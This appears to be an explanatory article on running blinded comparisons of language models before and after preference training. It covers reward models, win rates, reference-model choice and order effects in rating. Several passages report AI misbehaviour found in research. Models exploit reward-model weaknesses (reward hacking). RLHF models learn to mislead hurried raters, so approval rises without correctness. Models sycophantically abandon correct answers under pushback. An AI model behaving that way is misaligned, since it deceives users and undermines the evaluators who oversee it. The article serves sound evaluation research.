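# Blinded comparisons of language models before and after preference training

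## What is compared, and what a rise in approval can mean

A blinded before-and-after comparison tests how a stage of training changed a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers usually adjust such a model through preference training so that people, or a second model that imitates people's preferences, rate its answers more highly. Researchers then give the same questions to the version from before this training (the reference model) and the version from after it (the trained model). Raters judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the researchers compare the judgments.

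Preference training is meant to raise approval, so a rise alone is weak evidence about its cause. The answers may have improved, but they may also have become longer, neater, or more convincing where they are wrong.

### How preference training works

Language models begin with pretraining, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but does not tend to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how later training changes this, using a half-finished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with only pretraining, gave George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3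 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models gave the right name, but few readers would want the first answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model the question-and-answer form. People write good answers, or developers collect them from other models, and the model learns to imitate them. Much of the later work followed the pattern of OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and judge the model's own, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts.

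Imitation needs someone who can write the good answer. Preference training needs only someone who can pick the better of two. Suppose a prompt asks whether bread keeps longer in the fridge. Answer A is no, because starch hardens faster in the cold and the loaf goes stale sooner. Answer B is yes, because cold keeps food fresh. A rater picks A. The pair, with its verdict, becomes one training example for a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual recipe, which Lambert derives in full, rests on a formula from Bradley and Terry in which the probability of preferring A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

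P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training minimises a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A but the reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.3, it gives that choice a probability of 0.31, and the penalty is 1.17. Training then adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise A's score and lower B's. Once the two scores have swapped, the probability is 0.69 and the penalty is 0.37. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers per prompt, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs of answers to compare.

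In the last step, the fine-tuned model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. They calculate the drift as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs. An answer's implied score is then β ln(p_trained / p_reference), where p_trained and p_reference are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to that answer, and β sets the strength of the update.

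Production pipelines rarely run this sequence once. Developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Recent pipelines also include rewards that a program can check. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single reinforcement learning stage for reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences, with rule-based rewards for the first two and a reward model for general requests. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers trained specialist models separately and then taught one model to reproduce the outputs of more than ten of them, so the final model has no earlier version that differs from it only in preference training.

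### Correctness, approval and the reward model's score

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that are easy to confuse. Correctness is what the developer wants, such as a claim that is true or a program that does what it should. Measuring it takes a gold label, the best available verdict from someone or something other than the raters under study. Experts with no time limit can supply one, but they cost too much for large-scale training. Approval is the share of answers that raters, often in a hurry, judge correct or acceptable. The reward model's score is what training optimises, because developers can't afford to have a person judge every attempt the model makes.

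The score approximates approval, which in turn approximates correctness, and the InstructGPT figures suggest that these approximations are loose. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were not in their training data with about 70% accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues also changed the instructions, asking raters to put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

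The score can diverge from other measures of quality because training searches for answers that score well. A reward model's occasional errors on ordinary answers do little harm, but a training run tries a great many answers and reinforces those that score well, including those that do so by mistake. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues measured this effect using one reward model in place of human judges to supply "gold" verdicts. They fitted a second reward model to those verdicts and optimised a language model against the second. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declined. Penalising divergence did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*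 (2026) describes similar declines under DPO and notes that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the problem but helps less with each round.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is small. Reward models that reason before they score reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained, and the team built a larger reward model.

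A model can get a high score without fooling anyone. Wen and colleagues cite a summariser that was trained on an automatic metric and ended up writing barely readable text. Its score would rise without a rise in human approval, because a person would reject such a summary at once.

Approval rises more than correctness when raters share the reward model's weaknesses, which is likely because the reward model learned from people like them. In the bread example, a hurried rater who has always kept bread in the fridge picks answer B. The reward model receives the same kind of training example as before, but with the verdict reversed and nothing to mark it as a mistake. Over thousands of pairs, scattered errors of this sort mostly cancel out, but errors that many raters share do not. Wen and colleagues list several shared errors from earlier studies, in which people approved flawed answers that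 were assertive, flattering or long. A reward model can learn such a habit, training can amplify it, and the next panel of raters may then approve the flawed answers that result.

The language model is trained on the reward model's scores, not directly on the raters' judgments, so a trick that raises those scores will raise human approval only if it also works on people. Wen and colleagues consider such tricks harder to produce than ones that work only on the reward model, but in their 2024 experiment, approval rose while correctness barely changed.

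Preference training can also change a behaviour that appears nowhere in the preference pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave versions of the open model Olmo 3 multiple-choice questions that all of them answered correctly, then sent a scripted objection. The version after SFT abandoned its correct answer in 12% of cases, and the version after DPO did so in 32%. The preference data contained no examples of this behaviour. The tendency came from the choice of models that wrote the data. The model that wrote many of the preferred answers was 22.5 times as likely to give in as the one that wrote the rejected answers. In the official Tülu 3 versions, the rate fell slightly after DPO, so the rise depends on the training recipe. A comparison that shows raters only the first answer would miss this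 rise, because the first answer was correct.

### Judging one answer or choosing between two

In the basic experiment, researchers pick a set of questions, ideally ones not used in training, and have both models answer all of them. They remove anything that would identify the source, mix the answers and give them to raters. The researchers sort the verdicts by model only after the raters have finished. If the questions have gold labels, the researchers can also count how many of each model's answers were correct.

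Raters can judge one answer at a time, saying whether it is correct or acceptable. This measures approval, which might be 60 answers in 100 for the reference model and 70 in 100 for the trained model. Raters can also see both answers to a question and pick one. This gives a win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins, with 50% meaning no preference overall. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on win rates but also had raters score the quality of each answer from 1 to 7. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model in 85% of comparisons with GPT-3. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons with a baseline that had stopped after SFT.

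A win rate doesn't measure whether the winning answer was good, because a comparison produces a winner even when both answers are wrong or both are right. If the trained model gets exactly the same questions right as the reference model but phrases everything more pleasantly, its win rate could reach 80% while approval stays the same. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same limitation. Adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so pairs alone cannot show that an answer was good enough to accept. But side-by-side judging picks up small differences that a yes-or-no verdict would miss, and a rater who sees two answers contradict each other has a reason to check them.

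### Explanations for a rise

Say approval has gone from 60% to 70%. Any of the following could account for the ten points, and several can act at once.

- The answers are better, as when a new pharmacist gives correct advice more often than the last one did.
- Length or style has changed and the content hasn't, as with a CV that wins more interviews after a redesign.
- Raters recognise the model and mark it up for its name, the way a dinner guest praises the wine after glimpsing the label.
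- Raters learn, tire or drift in their standards over the course of the study; a teacher may mark the fiftieth essay more gently than the fifth.
- The order of presentation favours one model, much as a decent singer sounds wonderful right after a poor one.
- Wrong answers have become more convincing, like the confident mechanic whose mistaken diagnosis the customer pays for without a question.

Approval may rise because the answers have improved. On tasks where the answer had to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, the contractors who identified the fabrications were also raters. GPT-3 had also not been through SFT, so the whole difference can't be attributed to preference training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) offers cleaner evidence. It reports that a reasoning model improved after SFT, after DPO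 and after a final stage of training with checkable rewards, on benchmarks that include mathematics and code with checkable answers.

Style is harder to classify. Lambert says preference training mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in ability, and argues that style matters a good deal to how people take in information. A layout that helps a reader follow a right answer is an improvement, but the same layout on a wrong answer may only make the reader less critical. In that case the rise in approval is exploitation, because it comes from a weakness in the rater's judgement and not from a better answer.

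Blinding keeps raters from knowing which model produced an answer, so it removes only the influence of the model's name on their verdicts. In a drug trial, the organisers can make the placebo look like the pill. Here the text is the treatment, and researchers cannot hide it from raters, who have to read it. A habit of cheerful openings or bullet points may reveal the model even without a label, and blinding does not hide an answer's length. Nor does it prevent fatigue. If the trained model's answer always comes second, the order can also affect blinded raters, so researchers need to randomise it. Blinded raters can still be persuaded by a mistaken answer, and detecting this requires a gold label.

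## Choosing the earlier model to compare against

A before-and-after comparison reflects every difference between the two models, so the choice of earlier model determines what the study measures. Comparing the trained model with the pretrained one measures the combined effect of SFT and preference training. Comparing it with the SFT model comes much closer to measuring the effect of preference training alone. Either result could be reported as "raters preferred the trained model."

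### Candidates for the reference model

The raw pretrained model, which tends to continue a text instead of answering, usually differs most from the preference-trained one. Ouyang and colleagues picked a prompt in French to illustrate this, an instruction to write a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT wrote a story. Almost any rater would prefer the story, but SFT alone might have taught the model to write one. A raw reference model therefore suits a study of the combined effect of all training after pretraining.

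Even a base model may have had some of the training usually given later. Ettinger and colleagues explain that Olmo 3's developers deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in "midtraining", a late stage of base model training, to prepare the model for the stages that followed.

Giving the raw model a good prompt makes the comparison fairer. In few-shot prompting, the researcher puts a few sample exchanges before each question, and the model picks up the pattern without any change to its parameters. The comparison then shows how much training adds beyond what a careful user could get through prompting. The result depends on how much effort went into the prompt. For InstructGPT, two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 looking for their two best prompts, and the prompt that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score was chosen.

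In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) applied RLHF to models already fine-tuned on Python code. The largest model then solved more programming problems, but the version from before RLHF improved even more when the researchers gave it a prompt that included a couple of coding examples.

If preference training started from the SFT model, that model is the natural one to compare against, because it already answers questions. Differences that preference training doesn't explain come from whatever else the developers did in the last stage, such as using new prompts or mixing in ordinary web text.

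An intermediate checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Comparing it with the final version shows what the rest of the run added, but a habit that appeared early will be in both copies. If a model learned to flatter in the first tenth of the run, comparing the halfway copy with the final one may show no change in flattery.

Another option is a control model that starts from the same checkpoint and trains for just as long on the same prompts, but towards a different target. Without this control, a change attributed to preference training might come from extra training of any sort. For instance, a control trained on gold labels could show whether a rise in false approval depends on training towards human preferences.

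InstructGPT included a rough version of this control. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%. So fine-tuning on instructions doesn't always produce the same effect. But InstructGPT learned from different prompts than the FLAN and T0 models did. The public collections lean towards tasks with easily checked answers, such as classification, whereas 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The control therefore can't separate the effect of preference training from that of more suitable data.

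### One trained model, three win rates

Ouyang and colleagues compared the largest InstructGPT model with several versions of GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons (±3 points) against plain GPT-3, 71% (±4) against GPT-3 with the winning prompt, and 73.4% (±2) against the SFT model.

The last figure is easy to misread because the paper's introduction, in a passage about FLAN and T0, calls the comparison model only "our baseline". The methods section identifies it as the SFT model with 175 billion parameters. The team compared the other models against it because its performance was near the middle of the group.

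The Bradley–Terry formula converts these win rates into score differences. A win rate of 85% corresponds to a lead of ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7, while the 71% corresponds to about 0.9 and the 73.4% to about 1.0. On this scale, a good prompt removed roughly half of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 without any training. Plain GPT-3 was such a weak baseline that raters preferred even an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of its parameters.

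These scores also imply that GPT-3 with the prompt should narrowly beat the SFT model, but Ouyang and colleagues found that it did worse. The margins of error overlap, so chance could explain the mismatch. But leads between models also need not be additive. Bai and colleagues point out that if model A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, A's lead over C will probably be less than 4. Researchers who want to measure the effect of one stage should therefore directly compare the models from just before and after that stage, rather than subtract results against different opponents.

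Even the 73.4% comparison doesn't quite do this, because preference training started from a different SFT model than the baseline. OpenAI trained the two SFT models separately from GPT-3. The baseline had 16 passes over the example answers, and OpenAI selected its final version by reward model score. The model that went on to reinforcement learning had only 2 passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. More passes had improved human ratings, so the baseline was probably stronger than InstructGPT's actual starting point, and 73.4% may understate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI also mixed in pretraining text during reinforcement learning, but this made little difference to raters' preferences.

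A high win rate might also reflect the tastes of the contractors whose choices trained the reward model. To check this, OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors, who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. In a related test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had not been trained on, and their accuracy fell by less than 3 points. InstructGPT had evidently learned more than the quirks of a few people. The two groups could still share wider weaknesses, such as a liking for confident answers.

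The prompts could also have biased the comparison, because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. But raters gave similar verdicts on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

InstructGPT won most of its comparisons with GPT-3 and also invented less on closed-domain tasks, which are tied to a supplied text, so approval and accuracy can rise together. The SFT model complicates this result. OpenAI's 2022 web page *Aligning language models to follow instructions* has a table that includes all three stages. It gives InstructGPT a rate of invention of 17%, while the paper by Ouyang and colleagues gives 21%, pooled over three model sizes. The table below puts the page's figures next to the paper's win rates.

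| | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons in which InstructGPT beat this model | 85% | 73.4% | – |
| Invented content on closed-domain tasks | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 22% | 21% | 41% |

InstructGPT invented less than half as much information as GPT-3 but about twice as much as the SFT model. Raters still preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model. The SFT model's figure may be low partly because its answers were shorter, which left less room for invention. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it gave very short or degenerate answers on a separate set of prompts.

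TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit answers based on common misconceptions. The SFT model did no better on it than GPT-3, and InstructGPT scored about twice as high as either. So even with the SFT model as the reference, accuracy rose on one test and fell on another.

### Anthropic's training in several rounds

Bai and colleagues had no SFT stage with human-written answers. They started from a 52-billion-parameter model that had undergone context distillation, which trains a model to behave as though a fixed prompt always preceded the conversation. They describe this as much more like prompting than fine-tuning. Their reference model is therefore closer to GPT-3 with a prompt than to OpenAI's SFT baseline, and a win rate against it isn't comparable to the 73.4%.

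The project then collected preferences in three rounds. In the first, crowdworkers talked to the context-distilled model and chose between pairs of replies, making 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. In the second, the model usually wrote 16 candidates for each reply, and a reward model picked the one to show. The third round lasted about five weeks. Crowdworkers talked to RLHF models, which the team replaced roughly every week after retraining the reward model on new comparisons.

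Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from the third round to RLHF models trained only on the earlier data. But the newer models had about 20% more data and better training settings. To remove these differences, the team trained two more models with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only first-round data, and the other used an equal mixture from all three rounds. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained on the mixture, so the kind of data mattered as well as the amount. This experiment had the equal-budget control that the FLAN and T0 comparison lacked, but it compared two kinds of preference data rather than preference training with something else.

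The crowdworkers changed during the project. Bai and colleagues expect that the workers' quality improved, and say this complicates judging the weekly updates.

### Tracing a change to its stage

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four open models with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters before SFT, after SFT and after preference training. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers in Anthropic's public data. They then trained the resulting SFT model separately with DPO and with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, so both preference-trained versions can be compared with the exact model they started from. They used automatic tests rather than raters.

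Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average between the first stage and the last, and SFT caused most of the fall. Someone comparing only the raw and final models could easily have blamed preference training. SFT also caused most of the increase in stereotyping. The share of stereotyped statements that the models agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%. Preference training, by contrast, caused most of the increase in leaks of private information that a user had asked the model to protect.

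Toxic language rose slightly after SFT and fell again after preference training. Li and colleagues attribute this to what the model learns from at each stage. In SFT, it learns to imitate the preferred answers, 5.7% of which were highly toxic. Preference training contrasts those answers with the rejected ones, 8.6% of which were highly toxic, and so pushes the model away from toxicity. The net change was negligible, so comparing only the first and last models would have missed both the rise and the fall.

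The TruthfulQA result doesn't carry over to every recipe. In OpenAI's table, SFT barely changed the score. OpenAI had people write the example answers, used much larger models and scored written replies, and any of these differences might explain the disagreement. In work on factual accuracy, Lin, Gao and colleagues found causes of false statements in both SFT and reinforcement learning. One cause was training on facts the model did not already know, which encourages it to make things up.

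The effect of a training stage can also depend on an earlier one. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared reasoning models with their base models on two sets of factual questions. All four models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning became more accurate, while most of those trained with reinforcement learning without SFT first became less accurate.

### What to hold equal

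Even with the right reference model, researchers may run the two models differently, for example by using different prompt templates. A chat model is trained with special markers around the user's message, but a raw model's training data may not include them, so giving both models identical input can handicap one. Researchers can give each model the format it works best with, but they then need to put similar effort into finding each format.

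Small changes to a prompt's wording can alter the size of an effect. Ouyang and colleagues ran TruthfulQA with six sample questions and answers before each question. An automatic judge found 69% of InstructGPT's answers both true and informative, compared with 27% for the SFT model. When the team added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the figures fell to 32% and 21%, and InstructGPT's lead shrank from 42 points to 11.

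The same test shows why researchers have to decide in advance how to treat refusals. "I have no comment" is true but uninformative. When the judge counted only whether an answer was true, the SFT model scored 85% under the added instruction and InstructGPT 61%, even though the SFT model had looked worse by the other count. Leaving refusals out creates another problem, because each model is then scored on a different set of questions. A model that declined every difficult question would be scored only on the easy ones.

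Training can change how often a model refuses to answer, as well as its accuracy. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT increased both correct answers and hallucinations compared with a prompted model. Both can rise if the model gives fewer "I don't know" responses. For example, it might go from 40 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 40 refusals to 50 right, 40 wrong and 10 refusals.

A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer puts before the conversation. If only the trained model gets one, the comparison measures the effect of the prompt as well as that of the training. Researchers can give both models the same system prompt, or test both with and without it to separate the two effects.

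Sampling settings control how random a language model's answers are. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a program draws one. A low temperature makes the draw favour the most likely words. Top-p sampling limits the draw to the most likely words, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a chosen total, such as 95%.

The same sampling settings can produce different amounts of randomness, because preference training tends to concentrate the probabilities on fewer words. In one test of gender bias, Bai and colleagues found that RLHF models behaved much like the context-distilled models at a temperature of about 0.6. Using the same settings can also favour one model. The team turned off top-p sampling for all the models that crowdworkers compared, after finding that the RLHF models gave better answers without it. For their programming tests,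 they tried ten combinations of temperature and top-p and took each model's best result.

Length limits need the same care, because a limit that is identical for both models can still affect them differently. In OpenAI's automatic tests, every answer ended at the first line break. If preference training had taught a model to begin with a friendly opening line, such a rule would cut off the answer that followed. Any cap on length also cuts more text from the model that writes more.

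### Checkpoints as doses

A drug trial may give one group no drug, another 10 milligrams and another 20. A response that grows with the dose is better evidence than a single before-and-after difference. Checkpoints saved during preference training allow the same design. Suppose raters judge answers from checkpoints at the start, one third, two thirds and the end of a run, and approve 60, 66, 69 and 70 out of 100. If 50, 55, 55 and 55 of the answers are correct, approval rose after the first third without any gain in correctness. The two endpoints alone would show that approval rose more than correctness, but not when they began to diverge.

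The amount of preference training can be measured by the number of training steps or by the model's KL divergence from its starting point. Two runs with the same number of steps may produce different divergences. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the gain in the reward model's score was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Doubling the gain would therefore take about four times the divergence.

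The same team had crowdworkers compare snapshots from throughout RLHF training, including the starting model. Crowdworkers preferred the trained snapshots, but by less than the reward model had predicted. Much of the gap arose because the reward model had scored single replies at the end of dialogues that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models under test. Errors in the reward model could explain some of the rest.

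Because such tests are slow and expensive, the researchers also tried a version without raters. They split their preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against one of them. Both reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for optimisation gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model was exploiting errors specific to that reward model. But this test misses any errors that both reward models share.

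Human tests of neighbouring checkpoints need many judgments because the differences are small. Estimating a win rate near 50% with a 95% margin of error of 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 independent comparisons. A dose-response curve, which plots win rate against the amount of preference training, also can't identify which feature of the answers raters responded to. If answers grow both longer and more accurate during the same run, either change could explain the raters' preference.

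Until recently, few people outside the developers could run such studies on a complete training sequence. The Allen Institute for AI now publishes its models from each stage of training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a family post-trained with the Tülu 3 recipe, which the institute had earlier applied to Meta's Llama 3.1. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the public OLMo 2 models in four sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each size has a base model, an SFT model, a DPO model and a final model trained with checkable rewards. Researchers can compare the DPO model with the SFT model it started from, which they could not do with OpenAI's published baseline. Using the final model instead would add the effect of the checkable rewards.

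These stages apply different treatments in sequence, so measuring the effect of increasing doses of one treatment requires several checkpoints from within the same stage. The Olmo 3 release includes intermediate checkpoints as well as the model at the end of each stage. It also includes separate reasoning and conversation models built from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, and "RL-Zero" models that went straight from that base to reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses all of these lines of models to follow how a model changes during training. Sharing a base removes one large difference between the lines, but their data and amount of training still differ.

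Models with the same stage names may have been trained quite differently. For the conversational version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues chose preference data to encourage concise answers, so a change in length between its SFT and DPO models is partly deliberate. Apertus 1.5, another open family, goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, and a further alignment stage at the end.

Identifying the true earlier model can require checking the documentation. *Coopshift* (2026) compares base, SFT and aligned models from seven families. In the InternLM2 family, the documentation shows that the SFT version came from "internlm2-base-7b". The model named "internlm2-7b" looks like the more obvious parent, but it had gone through additional pretraining. A study that used it as the reference would have mixed the effect of that pretraining with the effect of SFT.

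## Masking, assigning and ordering the answers

Once researchers have chosen the reference model and decided how to run it, they must show raters both models' answers without giving either model an advantage. Most of this work is clerical, and mistakes are easy to prevent. They are hard to correct later, because researchers who collected verdicts in only one order cannot tell what raters would have chosen in the other.

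### From questions to verdicts

Researchers can draw the questions at random from the population they care about, such as a month of customer requests, before seeing any answers. Otherwise they might unintentionally favour questions that suit the new model. The number of questions matters as well as the number of verdicts. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models across ten Indian languages using about 90,000 human judgments, but only 20 questions per language. More raters would make the result for those 20 questions more precise without showing how the models would do on other questions.

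Both models then answer every question. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers decide beforehand which attempt counts, usually the first. Replacing a poor answer for only one of the models would give that model an extra attempt. The researchers also need a rule for empty and cut-off answers.

Next, a program removes model names, leftover template markers and anything else that identifies the source and that a user would not normally see. It must treat both sets of answers the same way. If a model gives its own name in an answer, the researchers can substitute a neutral word or drop the comparison. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models, and a vote there doesn't count if a model's identity is revealed during the conversation. But dropping comparisons can distort the sample if one model gives its name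 mostly on certain kinds of question.

The display can also reveal which model wrote an answer or bias raters towards it. On a similar site for programming, users learn the models' names only after voting, but *BigCodeArena* (2025) warns that they might still prefer the faster response even when it is worse. Showing both answers at the same moment hides the difference in speed. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two code suggestions, one above the other. Users in a pilot were confused when the two looked different, so the developers made them look alike. They also randomised which came on top. Raters may still recognise a model by its style.

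In the 200-question study, a program could assign each pair of answers to four randomly chosen raters, showing the trained model's answer on the left to two of them and on the right to the other two. That makes 800 judgments, or 20 per rater. If the raters judge single answers instead, each of the 400 answers can go to two raters. Each rater then gets ten answers from each model but never both answers to the same question. Random assignment keeps the strictest raters from getting mostly one model's answers.

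Showing each model's answer on the left in exactly half of the pairs is better than tossing a coin for each pair, because a coin balances the sides only on average and 200 tosses can easily come out 108 to 92. The sides should still change unpredictably within a session. A label such as "Answer A" should always refer to a position on the screen, not a model. Each session should also present the pairs in random order, because raters may learn or tire as they go.

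Each record should show which model's response came first as well as which one won. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had people compare pairs of responses, with the order balanced across raters. One of their measures of agreement was near zero, which they attribute largely to the balancing. The measure recorded choices as "first" or "second", so two people who preferred the same response but saw it in different positions counted as disagreeing.

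The analyst should work from a file that calls the models X and Y, while someone else keeps the key until the analysis is finished. Analysts make many decisions that can change a result, including which data to exclude. Broukhim and colleagues excluded 12 of their 106 participants for failing a check in which one response was plainly nonsense. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) left out 10% of tasks because the annotators' preferences were too far apart, and another 22% of samples because the overall preference was zero. Those exclusions made sense for training reward models, but in a before-and-after comparison they would change the win rate, and an analyst who knew which model was new might choose the rules that favoured it. Fixing the rules before collecting any verdicts gives further protection.

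### One answer or two on the screen

Single-answer judging measures approval, and side-by-side judging measures a win rate. Wang and colleagues collected a version of both by showing annotators two responses, having them score each for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and then asking which they preferred. Among pairs with equal scores, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference, so the choice picked up differences that the scale had missed. But annotators saw both responses when scoring them, so the scores may differ from those each response would have received alone.

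Seeing a second answer changes what a rater expects of the first. For the earlier question about whether bread keeps longer in the fridge, "No, it goes stale faster" is correct and would probably pass if shown alone. A rater who also sees an answer that explains why starch hardens and suggests freezing the loaf might mark the short one as incomplete, though it is just as accurate as before. Most users see one answer at a time, so a study of how often they would accept a model's answers should also show raters one answer at a time.

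Comparing answers can also encourage raters to check less. Most of the annotators Watts and colleagues asked found it easier than judging answers singly, because they didn't have to evaluate every aspect of a response. When judging single answers, they had to search online for invented content. When both responses in a pair contained invented content, raters still picked a winner in 53% of cases. Raters also agreed with each other slightly more in comparisons, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.54 against 0.49 for single answers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, since raters may only be agreeing about which answer looks better.

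Jeong, Park and colleagues found in *The Comparative Trap* that language models used in place of human raters had a stronger preference for long answers and an authoritative tone when they judged answers side by side rather than one at a time. People may not react the same way, but the result is a reason to test both formats in a study of persuasive wrong answers.

The rating options also affect the results. Wang and colleagues did not allow ties, because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences, but did offer "neither response is valid". Watts and colleagues allowed ties. A win rate that leaves out ties can look large even if most raters saw no difference. If 20 raters in 100 prefer the trained model, 10 prefer the reference model and 70 call it a tie, the trained model wins 67% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

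When a screen shows more than two answers, the extra ones may affect the choice between the two of interest. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) looked for this effect in ratings from 1,396 people who saw two to four answers at once, and found it clearly for only one pair of model versions. In its simulations, about 260 direct votes between an old and a new version gave the win rate with a typical error of 3 percentage points. Votes comparing either version with other models left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many there were.

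### A model of the order effect

When two answers appear together, a rater has to read one first. The first answer may set the standard for the second, or satisfy the rater so well that they only glance at the second. The second answer has the advantage of being fresher in memory.

In 1977 the statisticians R. R. Davidson and R. J. Beaver added an order effect to the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that turns score differences into win probabilities. As *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) explains, their effect multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor, which becomes an added constant on a logarithmic scale. For two models, this gives:

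logit P(trained model wins) = d + g, when its answer comes first

logit P(trained model wins) = d − g, when its answer comes second

The logit of a probability P is ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. Here d is the trained model's lead after removing the effect of order, and g is the advantage an answer gains from being shown first. If raters favour the second answer, g is negative.

Suppose the trained model wins 70% of comparisons when its answer comes first and 54% when it comes second. The logits are 0.85 and 0.16. Half their sum gives d = 0.50, and half their difference gives g = 0.34. Converting d back into a probability gives a win rate of about 62% with the effect of order removed. A study that always showed the trained model first would report 70%, an overstatement of 8 points.

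The same bias could reverse a close result. If a trained model always came first and won 55% of comparisons, and g were again 0.34, its win rate without the order effect would be about 46%, meaning that raters preferred the reference model.

If the trained model always comes first, every verdict depends on the sum of d and g, and no analysis can separate them. More raters would only measure that sum more precisely, so a study of two models needs both orders. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that larger sets of models don't always need both. Suppose A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. Adding the three logits cancels the models' strengths and leaves 3g, even though no pair appeared in both orders. This works only if one score per model predicts all three results and the order effect is the same for each pair.

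Unbalanced placement also makes the order effect hard to measure. In the human part of *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models understand persuasion, the correct answer came second in most of the items that annotators saw. If they chose the second answer more often, they may have favoured that position or may have recognised the correct answer.

### Order effects in people and in AI judges

The available measurements suggest that order has a small effect on human raters of text, more often favouring the second answer. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The gap was clearest among slight preferences, with 18.5% for the second response and 14.8% for the first. If order explained the whole overall gap, g would be about −0.13 among tasks where annotators had a preference. However, the researchers warn that stronger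 models may have written more of the second responses, so the figures don't isolate the effect of order.

Broukhim and colleagues isolate the effect of order better because they balanced the order of the responses. Participants read or heard two responses one after the other and rated each from 1 to 100. They rated the second response about 2.6 points higher, and the effect did not differ detectably between text and audio. When people who read the responses picked a winner, their two ratings differed by 41.7 points on average, so an order effect of 2.6 points would change few verdicts except in close comparisons. The result may not carry over to answers shown side by side.

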